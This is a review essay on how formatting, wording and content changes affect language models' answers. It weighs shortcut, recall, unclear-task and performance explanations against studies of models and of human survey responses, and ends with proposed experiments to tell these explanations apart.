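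Most of this evidence comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Opiełka and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion, but outside researchers can't run these tests on commercial models whose weights are private. The tasks are also simple, because a researcher has to know which token to look for and where. Yang, Li and colleagues traced task signals in 13 models but relied mainly on 17 simple tasks. Wong and colleagues caution that a model may use a different strategy when it can explain its reasoning or write the answer out, as current models usually do.

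A probe may learn the task itself instead of finding the model's solution to it. Suppose a hidden state records only which words a film review contains. A probe trained on sentiment labels can learn to add weight for "wonderful" and subtract it for "dull". It will then classify reviews well even though the model never worked out their sentiment. This is another reason to be cautious about the probes that Pecher and colleagues trained on unclear prompts. The risk is greatest when a probe has many inputs to weigh and few training examples, as with Venkatesh's 13 prompts.

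Testing a probe on different material reduces the risk. Wong and colleagues trained their probe to tell right options from wrong ones on science questions, then applied it to the colour questions without retraining. In the middle and late layers of both models, it picked out the right colour every time. A probe that had only learned school science could not have done this, so it was probably detecting a signal that the models produce for right options in general. However, both sets of questions had the same layout, so the result doesn't show that the signal would persist in a different format.

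## Surface shortcuts in place of understanding

If the shortcut explanation is right, a model may use a surface cue to pick the correct option without working out the answer.

### How a shortcut makes layout matter

Here is a question in a common layout:

```
Why are summer days longer than winter days?
A: The Sun is hotter
B: Our half of the Earth leans towards the Sun
C: The Moon is further away
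D: The Earth spins more slowly
```

Suppose a model replies with the letter at the start of the longest option line. This rule could do well on many exams, because a true statement often needs more detail than a false one. Here it gives B, which is correct. Now put two options on each line:

```
Why are summer days longer than winter days?
A: The Sun is hotter; B: Our half of the Earth leans towards the Sun
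C: The Moon is further away; D: The Earth spins more slowly
```

The longer line now starts with A, so the rule gives A. Someone who knew why summer days are long would still choose B.

Suppose the right option is the longest on 70 of 100 questions, and the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters. The rule scores 70% with the first layout. With the second, it never picks B or D, so it can't score more than 50%. An evaluator might blame the unfamiliar layout for this gap of at least 20 points, but the replies to the second layout would reveal the rule, because they would all be A or C. Changing the content would also reveal it. If the first layout stays and option A becomes "The Sun burns more of its fuel in the summer months", the rule switches to A.

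The shortcut explanation therefore predicts more than unstable answers. The model's wrong answers should be the ones the cue suggests. Its accuracy should be highest where the cue and the right answer usually occur together, as in famous problems with their well-known wording. And its answer should stay the same when the meaning changes but the cue doesn't. This last prediction is the most distinctive, since format sensitivity is the opposite problem, where the answer changes when it shouldn't.

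Most of the evidence comes from changing the wording or content of problems. Rewording a problem replaces its names, story or instructions but keeps its logic. Changing the content alters the problem itself, so it may need a different answer or a harder calculation.

### Instructions the models did not need

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested whether models use instructions as people do. The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some prompts asked this question ("Are we justified in saying that"), some asked a different one ("is this a sports news?"), and some included an irrelevant remark, such as advice on boiling bonito flakes. Most of the models were trained on 4 to 256 labelled examples that used the wording being tested, while GPT-3 saw 16 examples in its prompt.

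With these examples, every model did about as well with irrelevant remarks as with proper instructions. The 3-billion-parameter version of T0, an early instruction-tuned model, learned just as well with a misleading prompt that asked whether one sentence paraphrased the other, but more slowly with a misleading prompt about sports news. Most models did worse with at least one kind of misleading instruction, so they weren't just ignoring the instructions.

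The examples may explain much of this, because they show the task regardless of the instruction. But with no examples, a larger relative of T0 scored 78% both when the prompt gave a proper instruction and when it asked whether the text was grammatical. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that answered that question would have said yes every time and scored 52.7%.

This is good evidence that the model didn't follow the instruction, but weaker evidence about how it compared the sentences. Webson and Pavlick's models did reasonably well on a dataset designed to catch common shortcuts in this task, so a model can apparently disregard an instruction and still do more than match surface features.

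Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for instructions that raise accuracy despite being unrelated to the task. They had one model write prompts about personas, rituals or style, rejected any that mentioned the subject of the benchmark, and kept the ones that scored best on training questions. With these prompts, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% on new questions from seven benchmarks, compared with 60.1% for the best of seven standard prompts and 68.0% for a tool that optimises prompts for each task. In the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, the unrelated prompts did slightly worse than the best standard one.

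The model still saw each question in full, so it didn't need the instruction to know what to do. Part of the gain may also come from replies that were easier to score. Under the standard prompts, Qwen3.5-27B scored between 47% and 83% on grade-school arithmetic problems. That is so low for a recent model of this size that many replies were probably unfinished or unreadable.

### A test for predictable errors

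Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) turned the first prediction into a statistical test in *A Peek into Token Bias*. They say a model has token bias when changing some of a problem's words, but not its logic, shifts the model's answers in a direction the experimenter can predict.

They mainly use the conjunction fallacy. In the classic version, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second, although two things together can't be more probable than either of them alone.

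For each pair of original and altered problems, let $n_{12}$ be the number of pairs in which the model gets only the original right, and $n_{21}$ the number in which it gets only the altered version right. If the model reasons in the same way both times and occasionally slips, the slips should fall equally on both sides. The test statistic is

$$z = \frac{n_{21} - n_{12}}{\sqrt{n_{21} + n_{12}}},$$

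and values beyond about 2 in either direction are rare by chance. In the earlier example with a colon and a dash, ten questions flipped each way, so $z$ is 0. The answers were unstable but showed no bias.

In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo 500 new problems, each preceded by a solved example about someone called Linda. When they replaced that example with one about a man called Bob, the model failed 110 problems it had previously solved and solved 13 it had previously failed ($z$ = −8.7). They conclude that the models had tied the right reasoning to the name "Linda".

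However, the Bob example also has a different life story and lists its options in the opposite order, so the right answer is second instead of first. In Jiang and colleagues' description of the new problems, four of the five types put the right answer first, as the Linda example does. Unless they shuffled the options later, a model that copied the answer's position from the example would do well after the Linda example and badly after the Bob example, whatever the names were. That would still be a shortcut, but one based on the order of the options rather than the name.

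Another experiment changed one detail in the longer option. When the detail fitted the person's story, GPT-4o usually chose the longer option, as people do. When the detail was irrelevant, 360 of GPT-4o's 400 answers changed from wrong to right and 5 changed from right to wrong. This is a clear bias in the predicted direction, but it disappeared when the prompt included three solved examples, and GPT-4o then got nearly everything right. The model could apply the rule of probability once the examples showed that the question required it.

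Famous names had less effect than Jiang and colleagues' summary suggests. They write that they rejected the hypothesis of unbiased reasoning in every test that replaced a celebrity with an unknown person, but their table shows a significant bias in only 19 of 54 combinations of model and prompt.

### Famous problems, disguised and altered

All of those models are now out of date, but famous wordings still affect newer ones. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, gave classic probability paradoxes new stories, in most cases keeping the same structure. They tested models from eight developers, including ChatGPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 and DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning on and off. The models solved the classic versions almost perfectly, except for Simpson's paradox, but their accuracy fell by more than 20% on average on the disguised versions.

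The worst results came from models running without reasoning, including GLM 5, Qwen 3.5 Flash, Grok 4 and two Mistral models. Reasoning also helped on the study's wider set of 20 counterintuitive problems. Mistral Large 3 was the only model that didn't benefit. The average score on this set was 0.59 out of 1, and ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning scored 0.84.

Disguising a problem can make it harder as well as less familiar, because the reader has to extract the structure from a longer story. But some of the stronger models still recognised the original problem, so the drop may understate how much the other models gained from familiarity.

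One problem better distinguishes recall from difficulty, because Avena and colleagues changed its answer. In the classic Monty Hall problem, one of three doors hides a car and the others hide goats. After the contestant picks a door, the host opens another door with a goat behind it, and the contestant should switch. In the altered version, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable "golden sheep", which the contestant wants. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, opens an unchosen door with a sheep behind it and happens to reveal the ordinary one.

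| Behind the chosen door | Probability at the start | Chance that the host reveals the ordinary sheep | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden sheep | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Ordinary sheep | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The first product is twice the third, so the golden sheep is behind the chosen door with probability 2/3, and the contestant should stay. Several models still gave the classic answer, which is to switch. The altered problem is somewhat harder, but difficulty alone doesn't explain why the errors matched the classic answer.

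In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) altered riddles to make them easier than the originals. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is no trick. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, got 84.9% of the real riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. In 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles, they had looked for a trick. A hundred people did better on the altered riddles, getting 80.5% of them right and 50.5% of the real ones.

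Fascendini and colleagues also measured how well each model could continue a riddle word for word from its opening. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. Recall is therefore the best explanation for many of the errors, at least when models answer without reasoning, as they all did here. The wording may also play a part, since a question that ends with "How is that possible?" suggests that something needs explaining and may push any reader towards a trick. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, report similar errors on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, where models repeated stock solutions that no longer fitted.

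### When a reversed word makes no difference

In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) compared edits that should not change what a model's program does with edits that should. They altered the descriptions of 50 programming exercises from the website LeetCode and ran the models' programs against the tests for the original exercises. If an edit changes the task from finding the maximum to finding the minimum, and the program still passes the original tests, the model probably didn't account for the edit.

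With most of the prompt's words deleted but the name of the required function kept, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still passed about 85% of the time, close to their results on the full text. Ismailov and Asanova describe the shortest prompts as missing 90% of their words, but their method removes a tenth of the remaining words at each of ten steps, which would leave about 35%. When they replaced the function's name with a neutral one, the median pass rate fell to 65%. Recovering a task from its name isn't necessarily a fault, since a programmer who knows the exercise could do the same.

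The reversed words are stronger evidence of a shortcut. After an edit such as changing "max" to "min", a program that follows the new wording should fail the old tests. Only 54% of the programs did so when the function kept its name, and the other 46% solved the original exercise. With a neutral name, 66% failed. The models with reasoning, tested only with neutral names, were no better at following the edits.

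These figures could be wrong in either direction. If the function's name still refers to a maximum, the prompt contradicts itself, and a sensible reader might treat "minimum" as the mistake. Some of the edits, which a language model chose, may not have changed what a correct program does. In both cases, passing the old tests would not show inattention. But a program can fail the old tests because it is broken, so some of the 54% may not have adapted to the new task.

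### Predicting what a program does

In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) asked models to predict the output of short Python functions from a public benchmark, and changed content and wording separately. They changed the content by giving the same functions new inputs. They changed the wording either by rewriting the code without altering what it does, for instance by turning one kind of loop into another, or by giving the variables unrelated names.

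| Model | Original | New inputs | Rewritten code | Renamed variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 80% | 76% | 76% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97% | 97% | 88% | 94% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 99% | 96% | 98% |

GPT-5.2's score fell by about 20 points with each change, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely changed. GPT-5.2 predicted the output correctly for every tested input in only 56% of the programs, compared with 97% for Gemini. New inputs can make a calculation longer, but that is unlikely to explain most of GPT-5.2's loss, because the other two models handled the new inputs just as well as the originals.

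Spiess and colleagues also tried a longer prompt that told the models to keep track of data types and consider whether the program would crash. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the original items then fell to 76%, which closed the gap between old and new inputs. This could mean that the model had memorised the benchmark and that its 99% depended on seeing the published items with the published prompt. But the longer prompt also introduced errors. In about 4% of cases, GPT-5.2 predicted a crash where it had previously given the right output. Spiess and colleagues ran each model with its default settings, so the models may also have differed in how much they reasoned before answering.

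The same study shows that a model can miss a change because the task is unclear, rather than because it relies on a shortcut. When an input made a program crash, GPT-5.2 usually invented a normal output and identified the error only 15% of the time. The original prompt asked for an output and never mentioned crashes. Adding an instruction and an example about crashes raised the figure to 81%, so most of the apparent insensitivity came from the unclear task.

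### An irrelevant number in a physics problem

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, looked for cues that affect a model's confidence even if its answer stays right. One problem asks for the kinetic energy of an object with a mass of 2 kg and a speed of 6 m/s, and mentions the area of the laboratory floor. The answer is 36 joules, whatever the area. Each of their 155 problems has four versions that differ in one such detail, and algebra software checked that the detail couldn't affect the answer. Their measure is the largest fall in the log-probability of the right answer $y^*$ from the first version $x_1$ to any other:

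$$S = \max_j \left[\log p(y^* \mid x_1) - \log p(y^* \mid x_j)\right].$$

For the kinetic energy problem, Qwen2.5-7B gave the right answer every time, but $S$ was 1.03, so that answer was almost three times as probable with one floor area as with another. Mishra and colleagues counted a model as sensitive to a problem if $S$ was at least 0.5. By this standard, Qwen was sensitive to 70 of the 140 problems and Llama-3.1-8B to 32, and both models were sensitive to 25 of them.

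Some of the largest falls occurred when the irrelevant number was close to the answer. In one problem, the answer was 6.928, the distracting value was 6.9, and $S$ reached 10. The model may have shifted towards 6.9 because it was copying the distractor, which would be reliance on a surface cue, or because 6.9 is the right answer rounded. The measure can't distinguish between these explanations because it tracks only the probability of the exact answer.

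Switching off four attention heads in one layer of Qwen removed the effect in 20 strongly affected problems, while accuracy on 40 other problems stayed about the same. This suggests that the irrelevant number interferes with a calculation that doesn't depend on it. If so, the effect fits the performance explanation as much as the shortcut explanation, because a model that relied on the number should do worse without it. The same intervention had no reliable effect in the other two models tested.

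### From wording and content to formatting

None of these experiments changed only the layout of a question, but a few came close. Mishra and colleagues included problems that state the same quantity in different units, such as 200 W and 0.2 kW. Qwen was sensitive to all five problems they scored, with an average $S$ of 9. Five problems are too few to generalise from, and a model given a quantity in kilowatts may just be more likely to answer in kilowatts.

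Webson and Pavlick also noticed that punctuation made a large difference to prompts with irrelevant remarks, but proper instructions seemed to suppress this effect. This fits the underspecification explanation better than a shortcut in the task itself, because a clear instruction shouldn't stop a model from using a cue it relies on to choose the answer.

Recall could make a model either more or less sensitive to formatting. If a memorised solution depends on the exact text of a question, a new separator might prevent the model from retrieving it. GPT-5.2's fall on the original programs under a different prompt is consistent with this. But on the riddles and the Monty Hall problem, models retrieved famous answers after changes much larger than replacing a colon with a dash. A model that recalls an answer this readily should be unusually steady across formats and go wrong only when the meaning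 changes. Low format sensitivity therefore doesn't prove that a model isn't using a shortcut.

Real models' clearest shortcut based on cues that formatting can change is a preference for certain option letters or positions, and correcting for it usually recovers only a few points of accuracy. Shortcuts based on other layout features may exist, but they would have to account for Sclar and colleagues' finding that the same edit helps in one format and hurts in another. A single rule like "choose the longest line" would cause consistent errors, so a model would need many such rules, or rules that depend on several layout features at once, to produce this irregular pattern.

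## Whether unstable answers count against understanding

A model may give stable answers without understanding, by repeating a memorised answer in every layout. It may also have a sound method and still fail when the option labels change. Unstable answers could therefore be evidence that a model lacks understanding, but they can't prove it.

### The argument from failure

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, a philosophical paper on whether language models have minds, set out the usual reasoning in three steps:

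1. If a model has an ability, it should succeed reliably on every type of task for which that ability is enough.
2. The model fails on some task of that type.
3. Confidence that the model has the ability should therefore fall, because the ability no longer best explains the model's successes.

Their example is a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other instructors' tests. The tutor may suspect that the student cheated or memorised questions the tutor had reused.

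With formatting, it is hard to decide which tasks the ability is enough for. A model that fails the toy question only when it must reply in Roman numerals hasn't clearly failed a task of the relevant type, since replying in numerals looks like an auxiliary demand. Replacing a colon with a dash leaves the reply the same and seems to require no further ability, so the argument is strongest for the most trivial changes.

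### Understanding as treating equivalent questions alike

In a stronger version of the argument, consistency is part of understanding. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, start from the philosopher Gottlob Frege's observation that "the morning star" and "the evening star" present the same planet, Venus, in different ways. Someone who knows that both names refer to Venus should give the same answers about it under either name. They combine Frege's observation with Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of language lies in its effect on the world, and conclude that real understanding implies consistent answers across expressions for the same thing.

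They tested GPT-3.5 by having it paraphrase or translate each question and then answer both versions. If $r_i$ is the answer to question $i$ and $r_i^*$ the answer to the model's own version of it, consistency over $n$ questions is

$$C = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} f(r_i, r_i^*),$$

where, in the simplest case, $f$ is 1 if the two answers mean the same and 0 if they don't. The answers don't have to be right. A model that names Marrakesh as the capital of Morocco in both English and German is wrong but consistent. Because GPT-3.5 wrote the second version itself, it's hard to excuse a mismatch by saying that the model took the two versions to mean different things. GPT-3.5 was often inconsistent, even about simple facts.

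The case against the model seems even stronger when only the layout changes. People had to discover that the morning star is the evening star, but any reader can see that a question means the same with a colon as with a dash. If understanding requires treating equivalent questions alike, then changing the answer when only the punctuation changes is a failure of understanding, whatever caused it.

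This standard is too strict if it applies to every answer. Someone who knows that 7 × 8 equals 8 × 7 may still get one of them wrong when tired, but we don't conclude that they don't understand multiplication. If the standard allows for slips, inconsistency alone doesn't show that a model lacks understanding, and the evaluator has to ask why the model was inconsistent.

Romanou and colleagues found that surface edits such as typos did the most harm, while paraphrases did little and occasionally improved the results of open models. This pattern also fits poorly with the view that the problem is a weak grasp of meaning. If that view were right, paraphrases should do more harm than surface edits, since they replace more of the familiar cues. However, a language model wrote the paraphrases, so they may have used wording that models handle easily.

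### How far the replies reach

Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a failure counts against an ability only if lacking that ability is the best explanation for the failure. Their example is a model that miscounts the letter "r" in "strawberry". The model may receive the word as three tokens and have no direct access to its letters, so they compare its mistake to a limit of perception.

An added space fits this comparison only partly, because it can change the tokens but usually leaves every word of the question available to the model. The reply is stronger when it cites causes that researchers have measured, such as a scoring rule that misreads the answer, an unclear task or a preference for certain option letters. These causes explain many of the flips that follow a new colon or space. They don't explain flips that persist when the task is clear, the model writes out its answer, a reliable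 judge grades it and repeated runs rule out chance. To explain those, a defender of the model has to identify another specific cause, not just say that something interfered.

Their other reply is that people make systematic errors even when they have the relevant ability. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know the story is about Noah. People who commit the conjunction fallacy, as with Linda the bank teller, can usually reason about probability in other settings.

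These examples show that someone can make a predictable error despite having the relevant knowledge. They are less helpful when a model's error comes from an added colon. Moses is a plausible figure in a question about the Bible, so that error comes from the question's content, but a colon is unrelated to the content. We also have independent evidence that people know the story, because they will say "Noah" if asked who built the Ark. A defender of the model needs the same kind of evidence, such as correct answers to related questions, and the comparison with people alone doesn't provide it.

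### What one flip is worth

The value of a flip as evidence depends on how likely it would be under each hypothesis. Let $U$ be the hypothesis that a model understands a question, in the sense that it works from the content with a method that would also handle new questions. Let $S$ be the hypothesis that it uses a shortcut, and $F$ a flip after a colon replaces a dash. If these are the only two possibilities, Bayes' theorem gives

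$$P(U \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid U)\,P(U)}{P(F \mid U)\,P(U) + P(F \mid S)\,P(S)}.$$

Suppose that both hypotheses start at 50%, and that a flip has a probability of 30% if the model understands and 60% if it uses a shortcut. The result is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.30), or one third. The flip has made understanding less likely, but far from impossible. The other rows of this table change the assumptions:

| Situation | Chance of a flip with understanding | Chance of a flip with a shortcut | Probability of understanding after a flip |
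|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 30% | 60% | 33% |
| Crude scoring that often flips answers either way | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Careful scoring and a clear task | 10% | 50% | 17% |
| Shortcut is a memorised answer | 30% | 10% | 75% |

With crude scoring, the flip is equally likely under both hypotheses, so it isn't evidence for either. Careful scoring makes the flip rarer but more informative. In the last row, the flip is evidence *for* understanding, because a model that had only recalled a famous answer would probably have given it in both layouts.

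Stable answers are evidence of understanding. In the starting example, if the model's answer doesn't flip, the probability that it understands rises from 50% to 64%. One flip lowers that probability from 50% to one third, and a second would lower it to one fifth, but only if the two flips were independent under each hypothesis. If a single preference for the letter A causes ten flips, they provide little more evidence against understanding than one flip would.

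The percentages are illustrative, and estimating real ones would require models whose methods researchers already know. The two hypotheses also leave out mixed cases, such as a model that has a general method but sometimes uses a cruder one. But anyone who infers a lack of understanding from a flip assumes that models flip more often when they use shortcuts, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

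### How order and layout affect people

Layout also changes people's answers to a small extent, which extends the comparison with human error. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, analysed 548 experiments from Gallup telephone polls. In each experiment, half the respondents heard two answer options in one order and half heard them in the reverse order. On average, an option gained 2.2 percentage points when the interviewer read it last instead of first. The effect was larger for questions that were harder to understand.

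The order of the options also affects people's answers on rating scales. *Effects of Response Option Order on Likert-Type Psychometric Properties and Reactions* reviews ten studies that changed this order, for instance by starting with "strongly disagree" instead of "strongly agree". Average answers moved only slightly in nine of them, by between 0.04 and 0.18 standard deviations, and by 0.66 in the tenth.

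Even the spacing between survey options can affect people's answers. *Re-Examining the Middle Means Typical and the Left and Top Means First Heuristics* (Höhne, Lenzner and colleagues, 2021) describes web surveys from 2004 in which Tourangeau, Couper and Conrad added options such as "don't know" to the end of a scale. When these looked like further points on the scale, the visual middle of the list shifted, and on most questions people's answers shifted towards it. When a space or a dividing line set the extra options apart, more people chose them. Höhne and colleagues repeated the experiment with 131 people while tracking their eye movements, but couldn't clearly establish whether people focus on the visual middle or the middle in meaning.

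These people probably treated the layout as information. A gap before "don't know" suggests that it is a different kind of answer, and the middle of a scale suggests what is typical. In this they are more like a model that uses the layout to infer an unclear task than one that fails because of an arbitrary separator.

When people don't know an answer, position can have a much larger effect. In *Guess Where*, Attali and Bar-Hillel (2003) report that people guessing on an isolated multiple-choice question favor the middle positions by up to 3 or 4 to 1. Llama-30B favored A over D by only about 2 to 1, but that figure covers all its answers, including those it presumably knew. A position preference is normal in someone who is guessing but would be odd in someone who knows the answer.

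### Whether models show the same pattern

*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models on pairs of survey questions that differed in ways known to influence people, such as the order of the options or a wording that invites agreement. It also tested changes that people mostly ignore, such as typos. If the models reacted as people do, only the first kind of change should have affected their answers.

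None of the models matched the human pattern for all five biases, and all of them reacted significantly to at least some of the typos. Llama-2-70B came closest, but typos still changed its answers to the questions for three of the five biases. The chat versions of Llama 2 generally reacted less to the changes that influence people and more to the typos. People with firm opinions are harder to sway with wording, but in seven of the nine models, uncertainty was not linked to how much the answers changed.

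These models are old, and the study compared them with published findings about people, not with new answers to the same questions. Some of the typos were also severe. One question began "Do you thnik that pvarite citziens sluhod be aewolld". People can read this with a little effort, but the misspellings turn common words into strings of unusual tokens.

In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) made a more direct comparison by giving people and five open models the same instructions. One task was to rate how offensive a text was. Ten people rated each text under each version of the instructions, and each person saw only one version. The models gave 100 answers per text. The table shows how much each change to the instructions shifted the distribution of answers, where 0 means no difference from the distribution under the original instructions.

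| Change to the instructions | People | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly different conjunction | 0.31 | 0.03–0.10 |
| Labels in reverse order | 0.32 | 0.18–0.48 |
| Labels in capitals | 0.30 | 0.11–0.45 |
| Finer or coarser set of labels | 0.35 | 0.35–0.57 |

The human figures look high because two groups of ten people differ a good deal by chance, so the useful comparison is between rows. People's answers shifted by nearly the same amount whatever the change, which suggests that most of the shift was noise. The models' answers hardly changed with a new conjunction, but often changed a lot when the labels were reversed or capitalised. Capitalisation changes only the format, and it had no detectable effect on people.

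People's answers were not completely stable, however. Reversing the labels had a statistically significant effect on their ratings of offensiveness, and misspelling a label had one in a second task, which was naming emotions. The test may exaggerate these effects because it treated the texts as independent, although each person rated 20 of them. The high level of noise could also have hidden some small effects. Li and colleagues seem right to conclude that people are less sensitive than these models, but not immune.

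*Beyond Marginal Distributions (2026)* also reports that reversing the answer scale moved models' answers towards the later options by an average of about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. By comparison, the typical human effects in the ten studies would be only 0.01 to 0.05 if people's answers had a standard deviation of 0.3 on that scale. Models and people can also be biased in different directions. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators (2026)*, Braun (2025) found that models tended to answer "No" to questions in English, while people tend to agree.

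A fair comparison also has to test people under the same conditions, because assumptions about them can be wrong. Webson and Pavlick had treated models' success with irrelevant instructions as unlike human behaviour. Webson, Loo and colleagues later tested people in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* and found that people also ignored the irrelevant instructions and did the underlying task well. Millière and Rathkopf describe a similar correction. Researchers had reported that people beat models at matching subjects to verbs in deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models none. With a few examples in the prompt, the models did at least as well as people.

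### Questions of fact and questions of opinion

Saying that a format disturbs a model's answer assumes that there is a stable answer to disturb. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared factual questions with questions about politics and values, using models from four families and no random sampling. For each question $i$ and type of change, they measured

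$$C_i = \frac{\max_y n_i(y)}{N_i},$$

where $N_i$ is the number of versions of the prompt and $n_i(y)$ is how many of them got the answer $y$. If eight of ten versions get the same answer, consistency is 80%.

| Type of change | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 48.5% | 32.8% |
| Separators, spacing, casing and similar | 87.3% | 74.3% |
| Option labels | 82.7% | 77.1% |
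| Paraphrased instruction | 93.8% | 88.8% |
| Synonyms | 93.8% | 93.3% |

The figures for option order are suspiciously low. On a factual question, consistency can't be lower than the share of versions that the model gets right, so 48.5% would mean that these models got fewer than half of the reordered versions right on average. The figures are possibly this low because some comparisons used the option letters instead of the text of the options. In that case, a model that always chose the right answer would have a consistency of only 25% on a question if four orders put that answer beside four different letters.

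The figures for separators and spacing don't have this problem, and they show a gap of 13 points. The models may often have no settled opinion, so the layout helps decide which answer they give. But some of the gap could also come from small shifts in a fairly stable view, because opinion scales have options that are close in meaning, and moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" lowers consistency as much as moving to "disagree" does.

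*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, describes a study by Oh and Demberg that used moral dilemmas in which a model must choose between two outcomes. Changing the outcomes' labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the preferences that earlier research had attributed to GPT models. Lin argues that a test must give consistent results across equivalent versions before anyone interprets its scores as measuring a psychological trait.

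Unstable answers weaken claims about a model's values more than claims about its understanding. Part of having a preference is choosing the same way when the same choice comes up again, but understanding a question doesn't require having a preference. A person with no view on a fishing treaty may choose whichever option comes first and still understand what the treaty would do.

Even so, a reversal doesn't prove that the model has no preference. A strong bias toward the label "(A)" could outweigh a weak but real preference for saving more lives. Researchers could detect that preference by pairing each outcome with each label equally often and checking whether the model still chose one outcome more often.

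### Unlike a person and without understanding

The evidence supports the claim that models react to layout differently from people. To conclude from this that models don't understand, we would also need a reason to think that people's answers stay steady because people understand.

Some of this instability probably doesn't count against understanding. A double colon looks much like a single one to a person, but a model receives the two marks as token numbers that may have nothing in common. People may therefore ignore the extra colon as much because of their eyesight and years of reading untidy text as because they understand the question. Faint printing, by contrast, makes a question harder for a person but has no effect on a model that receives the same text as tokens.

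The general difficulty is deciding how finely to define an ability, which Grzankowski and colleagues call the specificity problem. For example, people usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs, but it is debatable whether something that lacks this discomfort also lacks beliefs. Similarly, giving the same answer when punctuation changes could be part of understanding, or it could just accompany understanding in people. Millière and Rathkopf suggest starting from human abilities when looking for abilities in models, without requiring every human feature.

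This defence gets weaker as the change gets closer to the meaning. If a model can't tell that "the dog is lazy" and "it is the dog that is lazy" describe the same situation, the failure concerns their meaning and is difficult to dismiss as a quirk of how models read. Pointing out that models are different also removes only one argument that they don't understand, and isn't evidence that they do.

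### Degrees and conditions of understanding

Understanding may come in degrees. Millière and Rathkopf tie competence to how general and flexible a system's computations are, and both can vary by degree. On this view, an answer that changes with formatting could show that a model's understanding is limited without showing that it is absent.

Understanding could also hold under some conditions and not others, which is a different kind of limit. Suppose one model gets 80% of questions right in each of ten formats, while another gets every question right in eight formats and every question wrong in the other two. Both average 80%. It makes sense to say that the first model partly understands the subject. For the second, naming the two formats where it fails is more informative, since its answers in the other eight are perfectly reliable.

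Neither description covers how well a model handles new content. A model that had memorised all the questions could score 100% in all ten formats and fail as soon as the names and numbers changed. Handling different formats and handling new content are separate abilities, and the second is arguably closer to what people mean by understanding. For example, a student who can solve any equation, but only on squared paper, understands more algebra than one who can recite ten solutions on any paper.

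As with auxiliary factors, someone defending the claim that a model understands could keep narrowing the conditions until the model succeeds. Evaluators therefore have to choose the conditions in advance and then test the model on new questions within them.

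## Experiments that would separate the explanations

When a new format lowers accuracy, several explanations can fit both the drop and almost any single change that reverses it. Separating them requires interventions for which they predict different results. Suppose a model answers a set of questions well in one format and badly in another, and repeated runs show that the gap exceeds the noise floor. The table gives the expected effect of seven interventions, with an asterisk marking each prediction shared by at least two explanations.

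| Intervention | Scoring error | Unclear task | Unfamiliar format | Performance failure | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A judge regrades the same written replies | Gap closes | Stays* | Stays* | Stays* | Stays* |
| State the task fully | Stays* | Gap closes | Stays* | Stays* | Stays* |
| Train on unrelated questions in the failing format | Stays* | Closes* | Closes* | Closes* | Stays* |
| Ask for the answer's words, not its letter | Stays* | Stays* | Stays* | Closes if the letter was the obstacle* | Closes if the letter was the cue* |
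| Allow more reasoning | No clear prediction | Shrinks* | Shrinks* | Shrinks* | Shrinks if the model also has a sound method* |
| Patch in activations from the working format | Closes* | Closes* | Closes* | Closes* | Closes* |
| Change the meaning, keep the working format | Answer follows the meaning* | Follows the meaning* | Follows the meaning* | Follows the meaning* | Answer follows the cue |

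Only three cells contain a prediction unique to one explanation. Testing one of these predictions requires an instruction that states the task without specifying how the model should reply. The MMLU instructions that Pecher and colleagues wrote specified both.

No cell is specific to the unfamiliar-format or performance explanation, so both need sharper tests. To test the unfamiliar-format explanation, researchers could train the model on text without questions, such as timetables or recipes, that uses the same separators and numerals. This training can't teach the model what a question in that layout asks for or how to answer it, so only the unfamiliar-format explanation predicts a smaller gap. A second copy of the model, trained for just as long on the same text in an ordinary layout, would control for extra training.

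Patching experiments would also be more informative if the activations came from a different question with a different right answer. Activations from the same question may carry the answer, which was the problem with Yu's experiment on symbolic names. If the patched model correctly answers the question it was asked, the patch must have supplied something general, such as the task or a way of replying. If it gives the other question's answer, the patch has only overwritten one answer with another.

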